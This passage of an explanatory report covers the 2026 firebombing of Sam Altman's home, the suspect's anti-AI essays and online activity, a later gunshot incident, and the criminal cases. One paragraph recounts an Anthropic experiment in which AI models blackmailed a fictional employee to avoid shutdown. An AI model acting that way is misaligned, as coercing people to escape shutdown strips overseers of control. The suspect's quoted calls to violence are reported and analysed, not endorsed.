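The slash and the letter both suggest that Moreno-Gama wrote before he knew whether Altman would live. This helps the prosecution show intent to kill, because someone who prepares a text for either outcome has at least thought about the victim dying. The letter also suggests that he wanted Altman to change course, and not only to suffer for what he had done.

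Villalobos dated the email to 10 April but did not give the hour or name the recipients. Police had Moreno-Gama in custody soon after 5 a.m., so he must have sent or scheduled it before then. It is unclear whether anyone could have read it in time to raise an alarm, or whether the emailed version included the list.

### How he came to the subject

In late January 2026, Moreno-Gama gave an interview to Andy Mills, host of the podcast The Last Invention. Moreno-Gama was 19, worked part-time and took community college classes, according to Longview Investigations, the newsletter of the podcast's producers. After his arrest, the producers released an edited recording of the interview, titled *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026).

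He told Mills that he was in high school when ChatGPT came out and welcomed it as a way to cheat on schoolwork. Then he became curious about how it worked and found videos of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others warning about extinction. He liked watching debates and hoped to see someone refute Yudkowsky, but he thought the replies mostly avoided the main arguments. He began arguing in YouTube comments and then with people he knew, until his mother suggested he join an organization. He said he joined PauseAI in 2024.

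### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama joined its server on Discord, a chat platform, which was open to anyone. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages in about two years. The group said that he held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events, and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and gave him a warning.

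That was probably a message of 3 December 2025, which *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes as "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (The Decoder, 2026). The message could be a call for protest or for violence, so a warning seems a reasonable response. Moreno-Gama stayed on the server, and PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had also posted in the weeks before the attack (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*).

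Critics of PauseAI described a closer connection. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter about what she sees as panic over AI, called him "an active PauseAI member" in a post that longform.social reproduced. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a commentary from Garry's List that is hostile to the movement, claims he held "six community roles within PauseAI".

The second claim may seem to contradict PauseAI only because "role" has two meanings. On Discord, a role is a label on an account, assigned by administrators or chosen by the user, often to show a country or an interest. Someone could have six of these and no position in the organization. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organization, told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had posted on the global server, not in her group's organizing channels, and never had an official role. "Active member" seems too strong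 for one or two messages a month, unless he did more elsewhere.

Outsiders depend largely on PauseAI's description of Moreno-Gama's messages, and the group has an obvious interest in making its connection to him look small. After the attack, PauseAI banned him and a moderator began deleting his messages, which the group said was routine for a ban. It stopped the deletion when it realized that investigators might need the messages, but it did not specify how many had already been deleted. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Discord then banned him from the whole platform for "off-platform behavior". That wording refers to conduct elsewhere, so the ban doesn't show that his messages had broken Discord's rules.

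Stop AI wants to end the development of advanced AI altogether, and its founders had left PauseAI after a dispute with Elmore over breaking the law in protests. The group said that Moreno-Gama joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. It said he stopped posting after being told yes.

The podcast's reporters sent him a private message asking what he meant by the question. He answered that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. This is his most explicit known remark about violence from before April, and the moderators of the two groups would not have seen it because it was private.

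Moreno-Gama's Discord username was a version of "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The username is weak evidence, since *Dune* has millions of readers.

### The essays

Six long posts appeared in a Substack newsletter under Moreno-Gama's name between January and March 2026. When reporters asked about the account on 13 April, Matt Cobo, acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said investigators still had work to do on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The posts are probably Moreno-Gama's, since they match what he told the podcast.

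In *AI Existential Risk*, Moreno-Gama (2026) used a version of the general extinction argument to conclude that extinction was "nearly certain". He wrote that AI progress was speeding up, that AI would soon do its own research, and that nobody knew how to make such systems share human aims. As his main evidence for the last claim, he cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which some models blackmailed a fictional employee in more than 90 percent of trials to avoid being shut down.

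That conclusion is much stronger than his evidence supports. A model's behavior in an invented office scenario shows that it can act badly, but not how likely AI is to kill everyone, and he offered no calculation. The estimates he quoted from industry leaders were also far lower: 10 to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going very badly.

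In the essay, he called for lawful action. He wanted governments to stop the construction of data centers, end AI research, gradually close existing data centers and make treaties with China and other countries. He said readers could help by sharing information, campaigning and protesting. But he also attacked the character of AI executives, repeating unproven accusations against Altman and telling readers that such people were "almost nothing like you".

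Moreno-Gama came closer to defending violence in *A Eulogy for Man*. In most of the essay, he argued that humanity should be preserved because people feel empathy for strangers and make sacrifices for ideas. Near the end, he praised the "Martyr", who will die for an idea, and the "Warrior", who is "willing to kill too", and asked readers to "follow the spirit" of both.

This would have been much harder to read as an announcement before the attack than after it, because the Warrior he described fights in wars and he named no target in the essay. He also wrote that a Warrior could never be sure of having done good, and might have to live with having killed someone "for no reason".

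eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* describes his tone as hardening over time. The known dates fit this only loosely. He sent the message about Mangione before the January interview, in which he argued for peaceful means, and the essay proposing treaties dates from the same month. He may have been moving back and forth, or saying different things to different people.

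### What he told the podcast about violence

Mills told Moreno-Gama that the interview was for a story about political violence, so Moreno-Gama had reason to be careful. He said that people should exhaust peaceful means "before we even think about violence", and that the remark about Mangione was a provocation nobody should take literally. When Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary, Moreno-Gama paused and said "no comment".

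Mills then asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman. Moreno-Gama said no, arguing that the companies had unlimited resources, that one person would not make much difference, and that the risk was too great for the reward. In the published recording, he gave only these practical reasons and did not say that it would be wrong. That could be because Mills asked whether it would be "wise," which can sound like a question about tactics. But a person who rejects killing only as ineffective could change his mind if he found a plan that seemed likely to work.

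### San Francisco, Redding and the unidentified woman

According to the police records that Maxwell summarized, Moreno-Gama checked into the San Francisco hotel on 6 April where a housekeeper would find a gun two days after the attack. He spent the night of 8 April at a hotel in Redding, more than 200 miles to the north, and returned to the San Francisco hotel on 9 April.

The authorities have not explained why Moreno-Gama went to Redding. He may have met someone, bought something or looked for another person on the list, but there is no public evidence for any of these. The trip would be a strange detour if he came to California only to attack Altman.

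According to the records, a young woman called the San Francisco hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. In June, police were still trying to identify her and were considering whether he had coordinated with someone.

A call about a checkout time is weak evidence of a conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime. The caller could have been a friend or relative who knew nothing about a firebomb. The request was for the day he left for Redding, two days before the attack, so it could not have been meant to help him escape afterwards. Police had more reason to look for her as a possible witness than as a suspect, because she apparently knew where he was staying and might be able to explain the trip.

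As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that police had found her or that prosecutors had charged anyone else. ABC7 San Francisco did not mention a second suspect in its report on the July hearing.

### No known link to Indianapolis

Someone might be tempted to connect the two incidents because Moreno-Gama checked into the hotel on the day of the shooting at Ron Gibson's house. He had also called for a halt to new data centers, in his essay and on the podcast, and the note at Gibson's house read "No Data Centers".

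The hotel record alone does not rule it out. Gibson put the shooting at about 12:45 a.m., which was 9:45 p.m. on 5 April in San Francisco, and Maxwell gives only the date of the check-in, 6 April. A person could have fired the shots, taken a morning flight and reached the hotel that day. Driving the roughly 2,300 miles would have been close to impossible, because 6 April ended in San Francisco about 26 hours after the shooting.

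No public evidence places Moreno-Gama in Indiana. The district attorney alleges that he traveled from Texas, and no official has connected him to the Indianapolis case. He opposed data centers because they make AI more capable, while the people fighting the one in Gibson's district mostly objected to its effects on their neighborhood. A shared slogan and date are far too little reason to suspect him of the shooting.

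The news from Indianapolis is also unlikely to have prompted his trip to San Francisco. The story broke on 6 April, the day he checked in, so he had probably planned the trip before he could have heard about it. The news could have encouraged him once he was there, but no published message suggests that it did.

### From the belief to violence

On the day of the attack, Altman suggested that it might be connected to a critical magazine profile of him that had just come out. But Moreno-Gama was already hostile to him, and had written an essay attacking Altman by name weeks or months earlier. The document and the essays point to extinction risk from AI as his stated motive, but this may not be the full explanation, because his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

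The belief is common, even among the people he opposed. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. To justify killing an executive, a person who held this belief would also have to believe that peaceful efforts had failed, that killing could be justified and that the killing would make extinction less likely.

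Moreno-Gama never argued in the two essays or the published interview that peaceful efforts had failed. He thought time was short, but in January he was still recommending protest and treaties. PauseAI's supporters also think time is short, and conclude that they should organize faster. In the week of the attack, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

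His writing is ambiguous about whether killing could be justified. In *A Eulogy for Man* he called it evil to endanger human lives, because doing so crushes the hopes of the victim and everyone who loved them. But he wrote that cruel and greedy men "do not represent man", and he described AI executives in similar terms. He did not conclude that killing them was acceptable, though the contrast makes an exception easier to imagine. Others who fear extinction explicitly reject any exception. PauseAI wrote that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Fortune reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned intimidation as well as violence.

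The high stakes could count in favor of a killing only if it would help prevent extinction. One death looks small compared with everyone dying, especially to someone who is nearly certain of extinction rather than someone who puts it at 10 percent. But OpenAI would appoint a new chief executive, and its rivals would carry on in the meantime. If the killing would also harden governments against the people asking for a treaty, the same stakes would be a reason against it.

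Moreno-Gama had made part of this objection himself when he told Mills that one person would not have much effect. His answer in the document seems to have been to persuade others to join in. Local News Matters (2026) reported that, according to the authorities, he asked readers to join his movement. If enough people attacked executives, the companies might no longer be able to replace them or ignore the threat. The plan therefore depended on followers, but in January he had told Mills that "not too many people would do it."

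It is less clear whether he also hoped to influence the government. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had tried to change public policy or coerce officials. Moreno-Gama had wanted new laws and treaties since at least January, but the published lines of the document are addressed to Altman and potential followers and contain no demands of any government.

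## 12 April: a gunshot near Altman's home and the doubt that he was the target

Someone apparently fired a gun from a car near Altman's property in the early hours of Sunday 12 April, when Moreno-Gama had been in custody for nearly two days. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man later that day. News outlets as far away as India and Australia soon described the incident as a second attack on Altman, though the police had not named him and OpenAI said it had nothing to do with him.

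### Two accounts of one night

The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, first reported the incident, citing an initial police report. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting*, which summarizes the Standard's account, a Honda sedan drove past the property, came back and stopped in front of it at 1:40 a.m., and the passenger reached out of the window and apparently fired a shot. Fox News (2026), which also drew on the Standard, wrote that guards at the property reported hearing a gunshot before the car sped away, and that a surveillance camera recorded its license plate.

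The police told the public less. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), released at 4:30 that afternoon, describes officers responding at about 2:56 a.m. to "a suspicious occurrence of possible shots fired" in the Russian Hill neighborhood. Officers learned that a car carrying two people had driven past "a residence" around that time. They traced the car to the woman, detained her and the man at an address in the city, searched a home there with a warrant and seized three guns.

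The two times don't necessarily conflict, since the guards reportedly heard the shot at 1:40 and officers responded at 2:56. But the 76-minute gap is odd, because guards who believed someone had just shot at the house, two days after a firebombing, would presumably have called the police at once. They may have been unsure what they had heard and checked the cameras first, or they may have called immediately and waited a long time for officers. Nobody has published the time of the call.

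The other differences affect how deliberate the incident looks. A car that passes a house, returns and stops suggests more interest in the place than one that "drove past a residence". The Standard's version is more detailed and apparently rests on video, so it is probably the better guide to the car's movements, but it does not establish the direction of the shot. In the passage that Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Home Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026) quotes, the passenger put a hand out of the window and "appeared to fire a round".

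The police reported no bullet hole, spent cartridge case or damage to any building. They also kept the word "possible" in a release announcing two arrests, which suggests they had not yet found physical proof of a shot.

### The case against the two people arrested

A license plate identifies a car's owner, but it doesn't show who was in the car. The police said they had probable cause to arrest both people but didn't explain how they had placed either of them in the Honda. The evidence could have been video of their faces, a statement by one of them or something in the home.

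Police booked both for the same offense, which isn't unusual even though only one of them can have fired the single round. Under California law, someone who knowingly helps or encourages a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out, so a driver who stopped the car to let the passenger fire could be liable for the shot. The police may also not have known on Sunday which of the two was the passenger.

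The three guns are weaker evidence than they may seem. Many people own guns lawfully, and the police have not reported that any of the three had been in the car, that anyone possessed them illegally, or that laboratory tests tied one to the shot.

### Negligent discharge and shooting at a house

The booking offense was negligent discharge of a firearm, under section 246.3 of the California Penal Code. Despite the name, prosecutors have to prove that the person fired on purpose, that doing so was grossly negligent, and that the shot could have injured or killed someone. Gross negligence goes beyond ordinary carelessness and requires that the person created a high risk of death or serious injury that any reasonable person would have recognized. Legislators passed the law in the 1980s largely to stop people from firing into the air at celebrations, which endangers anyone the falling bullets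 might hit. Prosecutors can charge the offense as a misdemeanor, with up to a year in county jail, or as a felony, with up to three years.

Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate and more serious crime under section 246. The person must fire "maliciously and willfully" at a house, an occupied building or another listed target. The crime is a felony, usually punishable by three, five or seven years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to show that Altman was at home, because a house counts as inhabited if people live there, even when they are all out. They also would not need to show that the bullet hit anything, because firing toward a house with indifference to the likely result can be enough.

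In *People v. Ramirez* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that anyone who shoots at an inhabited house also commits negligent discharge, and that the main difference between the two offenses is whether a house or another listed target was within range. Booking someone for negligent discharge therefore doesn't mean the police had ruled out a shot at the house.

It does suggest that they lacked good evidence of one that Sunday. San Francisco police had been willing to use a serious charge for the firebombing, booking Moreno-Gama on suspicion of attempted murder within hours. If the video had shown the passenger aiming at Altman's house, or if officers had found a bullet in a wall, section 246 would have been the obvious choice. Negligent discharge fits a shot into the air, or one whose direction nobody could establish. It also fits an early stage of an investigation, when officers pick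 the offense they can most easily support and leave any other charges to prosecutors.

The choice reveals much less about motive. Neither offense requires one, and a person who fired into the air to frighten Altman could be booked the same way as someone who did it as a drunken stunt. California's criminal threats law would not obviously cover such a shot, because it requires a threat in words, and no account of the incident mentions any words.

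### What the prosecutors did

Several outlets, including Fox News, wrote that police had "charged" the two people. In California, police arrest and book suspects, but the district attorney decides whether to charge them. Both people were still in custody on Monday 13 April, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026).

San Francisco must charge and arraign a jailed suspect within 48 hours or release him, according to a Mission Local (2026) report on an unrelated shooting. Sundays don't count, so the deadline in this case would have fallen around the middle of the week. In the unrelated case, a police source said investigators had probably hoped to find more evidence after the arrest. Prosecutors generally want stronger evidence than an arrest requires, so some arrests never lead to a charge.

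As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the district attorney had charged either person, declined to charge them or was still considering it, and no report of an official finding on motive. The lack of reports doesn't prove that prosecutors dropped the matter. A minor gun case can pass through a city court without a press release, and most reporters who covered the arrests had no particular reason to follow it once the link to Altman looked doubtful.

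In late November, the police release was still on the department's website, with the investigation still listed as "open and active". Police departments seldom revise old releases, so this is poor evidence that detectives were still working on the case. Even if prosecutors let the 48 hours pass, they could file charges later. California generally allows three years for either offense, which would give them until April 2029.

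### OpenAI's denial

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News on Monday morning that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that there was no indication that anyone was targeting his home. OpenAI gave The Daily Wire essentially the same answer for its article *AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted*.

OpenAI's denial made two claims: that the incident was unrelated, and that there was "no indication" of targeting. The first is stronger, since to know this, OpenAI would need to know why someone fired the gun. The second means only that nobody had found a sign of targeting by about a day and a half after the shot. OpenAI published no evidence for either claim, and the police neither endorsed nor contradicted the denial. The Next Web noted that the police had not publicly confirmed whether someone had aimed at the property or the location was a coincidence.

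OpenAI was still in a good position to know. Altman's guards had heard the shot, his cameras had reportedly filmed the car, and the company was already working with the police on the firebombing. It may have wanted to play down interest in Altman's home to avoid attracting imitators. But it had promptly confirmed Friday's attack, and Altman had published a family photo hoping to deter another. A second attack would also have strengthened his appeal for calmer rhetoric. The denial therefore deserves considerable weight, though less than a finding by investigators would.

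The main evidence that Altman was the target is that somebody apparently stopped outside his property two days after a man allegedly tried to burn it, when its location had been in the news all weekend. This is suspicious, but there are ordinary explanations. It was late on a Saturday night, when people are more likely to be drunk and reckless. SFist (2026) reported that the arrest took place nearby, and people who live or spend time in a neighborhood have many reasons to drive down the same street twice. The publicity could also have drawn someone to look at the house, and that person might have fired a gun as a stupid joke. In that case, Altman would have been the reason for the visit but not the target of an attack.

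Nobody has reported a note, a threat, an online post or any remark about AI by either of the people arrested. The other two incidents each involved a written message, one about data centers and the other about extinction. The lack of such reports here is only modest evidence against an attack over AI, since detectives could have found something on a phone and kept it private, but it leaves that theory with very little support.

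The gunshot also has no known link to Moreno-Gama. The Associated Press story on Monday's news conference about the firebombing, where the district attorney, the police chief and a senior FBI official appeared, does not mention it. In June, Maxwell reported that police were trying to identify the young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel. Police had learned the name of the woman arrested on 12 April two months earlier, and detectives had apparently found no reason to think she was the caller.

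### How "possible shots" became a second attack

Most of the coverage drew on the Standard's story and the police release. Reporters who used only the release had no reason to mention Altman. CBS News' *2 arrested after shots fired in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighborhood*, for example, describes a car passing a home and does not name the owner. But KION, another California station, carried a video from KPIX, the CBS station in San Francisco, on its website under the title *Sam Altman's San Francisco home attacked for second time in past week*.

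Other outlets combined the two sources and lost some of the caution in each. Shapiro's ABC News article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed the claim in its headline to the police, who had not reported that a bullet hit anything. The article later acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately targeted the house. The Independent's *Shots fired at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) also described the home as "struck by gunfire" before adding the same caveat. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* opens more cautiously than its headline, stating that the house "may have been the target".

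These caveats are accurate but concern only the motive. The police had not publicly confirmed that anyone had fired toward Altman's house, yet a reader would still conclude that a bullet had hit it and that only the motive was in doubt.

Complex's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Targeted in Drive-By Shooting After Molotov Attack* and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI CEO's home targeted in attempted drive-by just days after Molotov attack* (2026) both present the suspicion that Altman was targeted as a police conclusion. They may be based on the initial police report rather than the release, but published descriptions of that report cover what the car and the passenger did and give no motive. Business Today (2026) made a worse mistake by reporting that police had arrested "two suspects linked to the firebomb attack", which implicated two people in a crime for which police had already arrested someone else.

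The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) went online at 5:29 a.m. on Monday, San Francisco time, probably before OpenAI gave Fox News its denial. It did report that the police had mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. Cyber Daily's article is dated 14 April in Australia, so it probably came out after the denial.

Fox News put the denial in the third paragraph of its story, which WHMI, a Michigan radio station, republished, including the denial. The Next Web and Gizchina, a technology site, repeated the denial and credited Fox News. The Daily Wire printed it too, but its headline presented the gunshot as AI-related violence targeting Altman, the opposite of what the company had told the outlet.

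Gizmodo also contacted OpenAI, but the statement it printed was the general one condemning violence against people at any AI lab. Readers could easily take that statement, under a headline about a second attack, as confirmation that OpenAI saw the gunshot as political violence. OpenAI may have sent Gizmodo only this statement.

On Tuesday, a day after the denial, Fortune (2026) still described two people who "allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car", but said it was unclear whether they had targeted him. ABC's article, with its headline about a home struck by gunfire, was still online at the end of May.

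## The case against Moreno-Gama, April to December 2026

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, and federal prosecutors announced charges against Daniel Moreno-Gama on Monday 13 April. The two cases cover the same morning, but only the state has charged him with trying to kill someone. If a jury convicts him on the state charges, he could go to prison for life.

### Why there are two cases

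In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a state and the federal government are separate sovereigns, so each can prosecute a person for conduct that breaks the laws of both. California gives defendants more protection. Under section 656 of its Penal Code, a federal conviction or acquittal is a defense to a later state charge for the same act. If the federal case ended first, Moreno-Gama's lawyers could try to use this defense against some of the state counts.

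Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama under a law against arson and another against unregistered weapons. They could not easily have charged attempted murder themselves, because the federal laws against it mostly protect federal officials or apply on federal property, and Altman is a private citizen.

The arson law covers only property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it, which may be a problem for the part of the case about Altman's houses. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), which also concerned a Molotov cocktail thrown at a house, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home not used for business. Villalobos wrote in the affidavit that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce, but she made no such claim about the houses.

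The arson charge therefore probably depends mainly on the headquarters, where no fire was reported. Because prosecutors charged an attempt, they would have to show that Moreno-Gama meant to set fire to the building and took a substantial step toward it. Bringing kerosene and a lighter to the doors and trying to break in would probably be enough. The charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and a judge normally cannot impose less than five.

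The weapons charge is simpler because prosecutors would need to prove that Moreno-Gama had the firebomb and knew what it was, but not what he planned to do with it. Federal law requires people to register destructive devices, and the federal firearms bureau told Villalobos that Moreno-Gama had registered nothing. The maximum sentence is 10 years, so he could face up to 30 in the federal case if a judge made him serve the two sentences one after the other.

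Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported in early May that the Justice Department had brought "new charges", but these were the same two charges from 13 April.

### The state charges

The San Francisco District Attorney lists eight counts for the attack on the house and three for the headquarters. Reports that give a total of eight omit the headquarters counts. The house counts include two of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for the security guard at his home, and one of igniting a destructive device with intent to murder. The other five are arson of the gate, attempted arson and three possession offenses. The headquarters counts are attempted arson of an occupied building, possession of a flammable substance and attempted criminal threats.

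Jenkins said the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). The possible life sentences come from the three counts that require intent to kill. Premeditated attempted murder and igniting a destructive device with intent to murder both carry life with the possibility of parole. Attempted murder without premeditation carries up to nine years.

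His public defender, Diamond Ward, is therefore disputing the most important counts when she calls the case "a property crime, at best". A jury that agreed with her could still convict him of serious offenses. One possession count, which carries up to seven years, covers anyone who has a destructive device and intends to injure or frighten a person or to damage property. The federal arson charge would still carry its five-year minimum.

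### Whether he meant to kill Altman

The dispute over attempted murder is about whether Moreno-Gama intended to kill, since throwing a lit firebomb at someone's house is plainly a direct step toward killing if the thrower wants that person dead. Recklessness isn't enough. Someone who firebombs a house knowing that a person inside might die, but not wanting it, could be guilty of murder if the person died, but not of attempted murder if everyone survived.

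The document that police found on Moreno-Gama is the prosecution's best evidence, because its author wrote about killing Altman and seemed to expect him to die. According to prosecutors' court filings, reported by KTVU, Moreno-Gama wrote it before he traveled from Texas. If so, he had been thinking about killing Altman for at least four days, because he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April.

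The U.S. Attorney's Office overstated this evidence slightly when it announced that Moreno-Gama had "admitted to attempting to kill" Altman in the document. He appears to have written the passage before the attack, so it is evidence of a plan rather than a confession.

Ward told reporters in May that her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" and had acted because of a mental health crisis, "not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press article *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He did recommend treaties and protest in January. But that is weak evidence of what he wanted in April, when he was carrying a text that urged people to kill. The defense could argue more plausibly that the text was a wild exaggeration by someone who was ill, and that he only threw one bottle and ran away.

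His alleged remark to the guards at the headquarters, that he had come to kill anyone inside, is weaker evidence. It shows that he was willing to talk about killing, but it concerned different people in a different place. The charge based on it also doesn't require proof that he meant it. California's criminal threats law covers a speaker who intends his words to be taken as a threat, even if he doesn't intend to carry it out.

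At the May bail hearing, prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks. She listed a rented car, a gun, ammunition, the drive from Texas and the purchase of kerosene, Courthouse News reported. This is good evidence of premeditation, but most of the list would also fit a plan to burn buildings. The gun is the hardest to explain that way, though nothing published shows that he took it to Altman's house.

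The time of the attack could support either side. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama chose an hour when Altman would be asleep and vulnerable, but someone who wanted only to damage a gate would also come at night, when fewer people are around.

Ward relies on the result, a burned gate and no injuries. That is weak evidence of intent, because someone who meant to kill but threw badly could leave the same damage as someone who meant only to frighten.

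It may matter more that he allegedly threw one firebomb and left. Luke Martin, a deputy police chief, said officers found "additional incendiary devices" on him at the headquarters, according to ABC News. If these were finished firebombs and he had them at Altman's house, the defense could ask why someone determined to kill did not throw a second one. Prosecutors could answer that he was saving them for OpenAI. However, the state's charges for the headquarters mention a flammable substance rather than a destructive device, which suggests prosecutors were not sure in April that anything he had there was a complete firebomb.

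Leaving aside his mental state, the published evidence that he intended to kill Altman looks fairly strong, mainly because of the document. Without it, prosecutors would have only a small fire, a remark made elsewhere and purchases that fit arson equally well.

### The count for the security guard

The second attempted murder count is harder to prove. California courts do not let prosecutors transfer an intent to kill from one person to another in attempted murder cases, so showing that Moreno-Gama wanted Altman dead would not be enough. The passages investigators have quoted from the document do not mention a guard, and Moreno-Gama may not have known one was there.

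Prosecutors have one well-established way around this. A person who wants to kill a particular target may choose a method that will kill everyone nearby, such as a bomb on a plane, and a jury can then conclude that he intended all those deaths. In *People v. Canizales* (2019), the California Supreme Court limited this argument to cases where the only reasonable conclusion is that the attacker meant to create a zone of deadly harm around the target. It isn't enough that he knew he was putting others in danger.

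Trevisan seemed to make a similar argument when she said that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house with the fire or as they fled it. But a single firebomb that landed on or near a gate is very different from a bomb on a plane. A jury could reasonably conclude that he wanted to kill Altman and didn't think about anyone else.

### Autism and psychosis

Ward said from the first hearing that Moreno-Gama had been in an "acute mental health crisis". She also said he is autistic, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Autism and psychosis would affect the case very differently. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that does not prevent a person from forming an intention or knowing that killing is wrong. It could help a jury understand his manner or his intense interest in one subject, but on its own it is a weak defense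 to the charges.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. Moreno-Gama's fear of AI is poor evidence of it, since many people who are not ill share that fear, including some who run AI companies, so doctors would need to point to other symptoms. Ward told the court in May that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The February date suggests that his lawyers did not invent the illness after his arrest. His parents also said that they had been trying to get him effective treatment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

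Jenkins said in April that she had no evidence of a mental health problem. She described Moreno-Gama as someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be" and pursued it diligently, Courthouse News reported. But a person can be psychotic and still plan carefully, and the mission itself can come from a delusion. By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis, which made it much harder for her to doubt that he was ill. She could still argue that the illness did not stop him from intending to kill.

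California law gives the defense two main ways to use the illness at trial. First, his lawyers could present evidence that, because of the illness, he did not actually form an intent to kill. An expert could describe his condition to the jury but could not testify about whether he had that intent. This defense might work if he was too confused to understand what the firebomb could do, but not if he understood and wanted Altman dead for a delusional reason, because that is still an intent to kill.

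Insanity is a separate plea, for which the defense would have to show that he did not understand what he was doing or could not tell right from wrong. If the plea succeeded, he would normally go to a secure hospital. His writing in the document about urging others to "kill and commit crimes" could hurt this argument, because it suggests he knew the acts were illegal. He could reply that he was too ill to see that they were morally wrong, which California courts also consider. The reports on his plea mention only "not guilty", and his lawyers have not publicly said that they will argue insanity.

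The two sides have also argued over access to his medical records. Trevisan complained in May that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report and called this misleading. Ward answered that she had handed over what she intended to use, and that prosecutors had no right to more until 30 days before trial. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how well the doctors' findings support her account.

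### The hearings in April and May

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. Judge Kenneth Wine agreed to postpone the arraignment, where a defendant hears the charges and enters a plea, and ordered Moreno-Gama to stay in jail. Wine also issued a protective order that would forbid him to approach or contact Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he were released.

Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on 1 May, before Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson. Prosecutors asked Hixson to detain him, arguing that he was dangerous and might flee. His federal public defender, Jodi Linker, said she would normally have sought his release but saw no reason to while the state was holding him. She reserved the right to ask later. Hixson placed him in the custody of the US Marshals Service and set a preliminary hearing for 12 May.

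On 5 May, Ward entered not guilty pleas to all the state charges. She also asked for a mental health evaluation, which the judge granted.

Wine held a bail hearing a week later. Ward asked him to release Moreno-Gama without bail or set bail at $10,000, saying that Moreno-Gama had no criminal record, that his mother had moved to support him and that churches in Texas and California would help. Trevisan replied that his family's support had not stopped him in April. Wine refused the request, finding clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill", but said that at a bail hearing he had to protect the public.

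This ruling is not a finding of guilt, and Wine did not have to decide what Moreno-Gama had intended. Even if Wine had released him, Hixson's order would probably have kept him in custody.

### Whether Altman's wealth affected the charges

Moreno-Gama's lawyers have repeatedly argued that prosecutors are treating him harshly because Altman is rich. Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable man's illness to win a billionaire's support. Nuha Abusamra, another of his public defenders, asked Wine whether the case would look the same if the alleged victim were "a normal member of the public". Trevisan called the suggestion "offensive and untrue", and Jenkins said she would charge anyone who came to the city to commit murder.

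Jenkins has the better argument on the charge of attempting to murder Altman. If someone threw a firebomb at an ordinary resident's house and police then found a man with a written account of killing that resident, prosecutors would have good grounds for the same charge. The count involving the guard looks more aggressive, but prosecutors often file their most ambitious charges first and drop some later, whoever the victim is.

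The federal response was more unusual, because few gate fires attract comment from such senior officials. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised an aggressive prosecution, and the FBI director, Kash Patel, posted about the search in Texas. Matt Cobo, acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said that the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders".

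### Mental health diversion

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for mental health diversion. Under this California procedure, a judge can suspend a felony prosecution for up to two years while the accused gets treatment, and dismisses the charges if the treatment goes well. Ward told reporters afterward that the defense was not pursuing diversion "at this time", ABC7 San Francisco reported. She said he was receiving treatment and needed "care and not to be caged".

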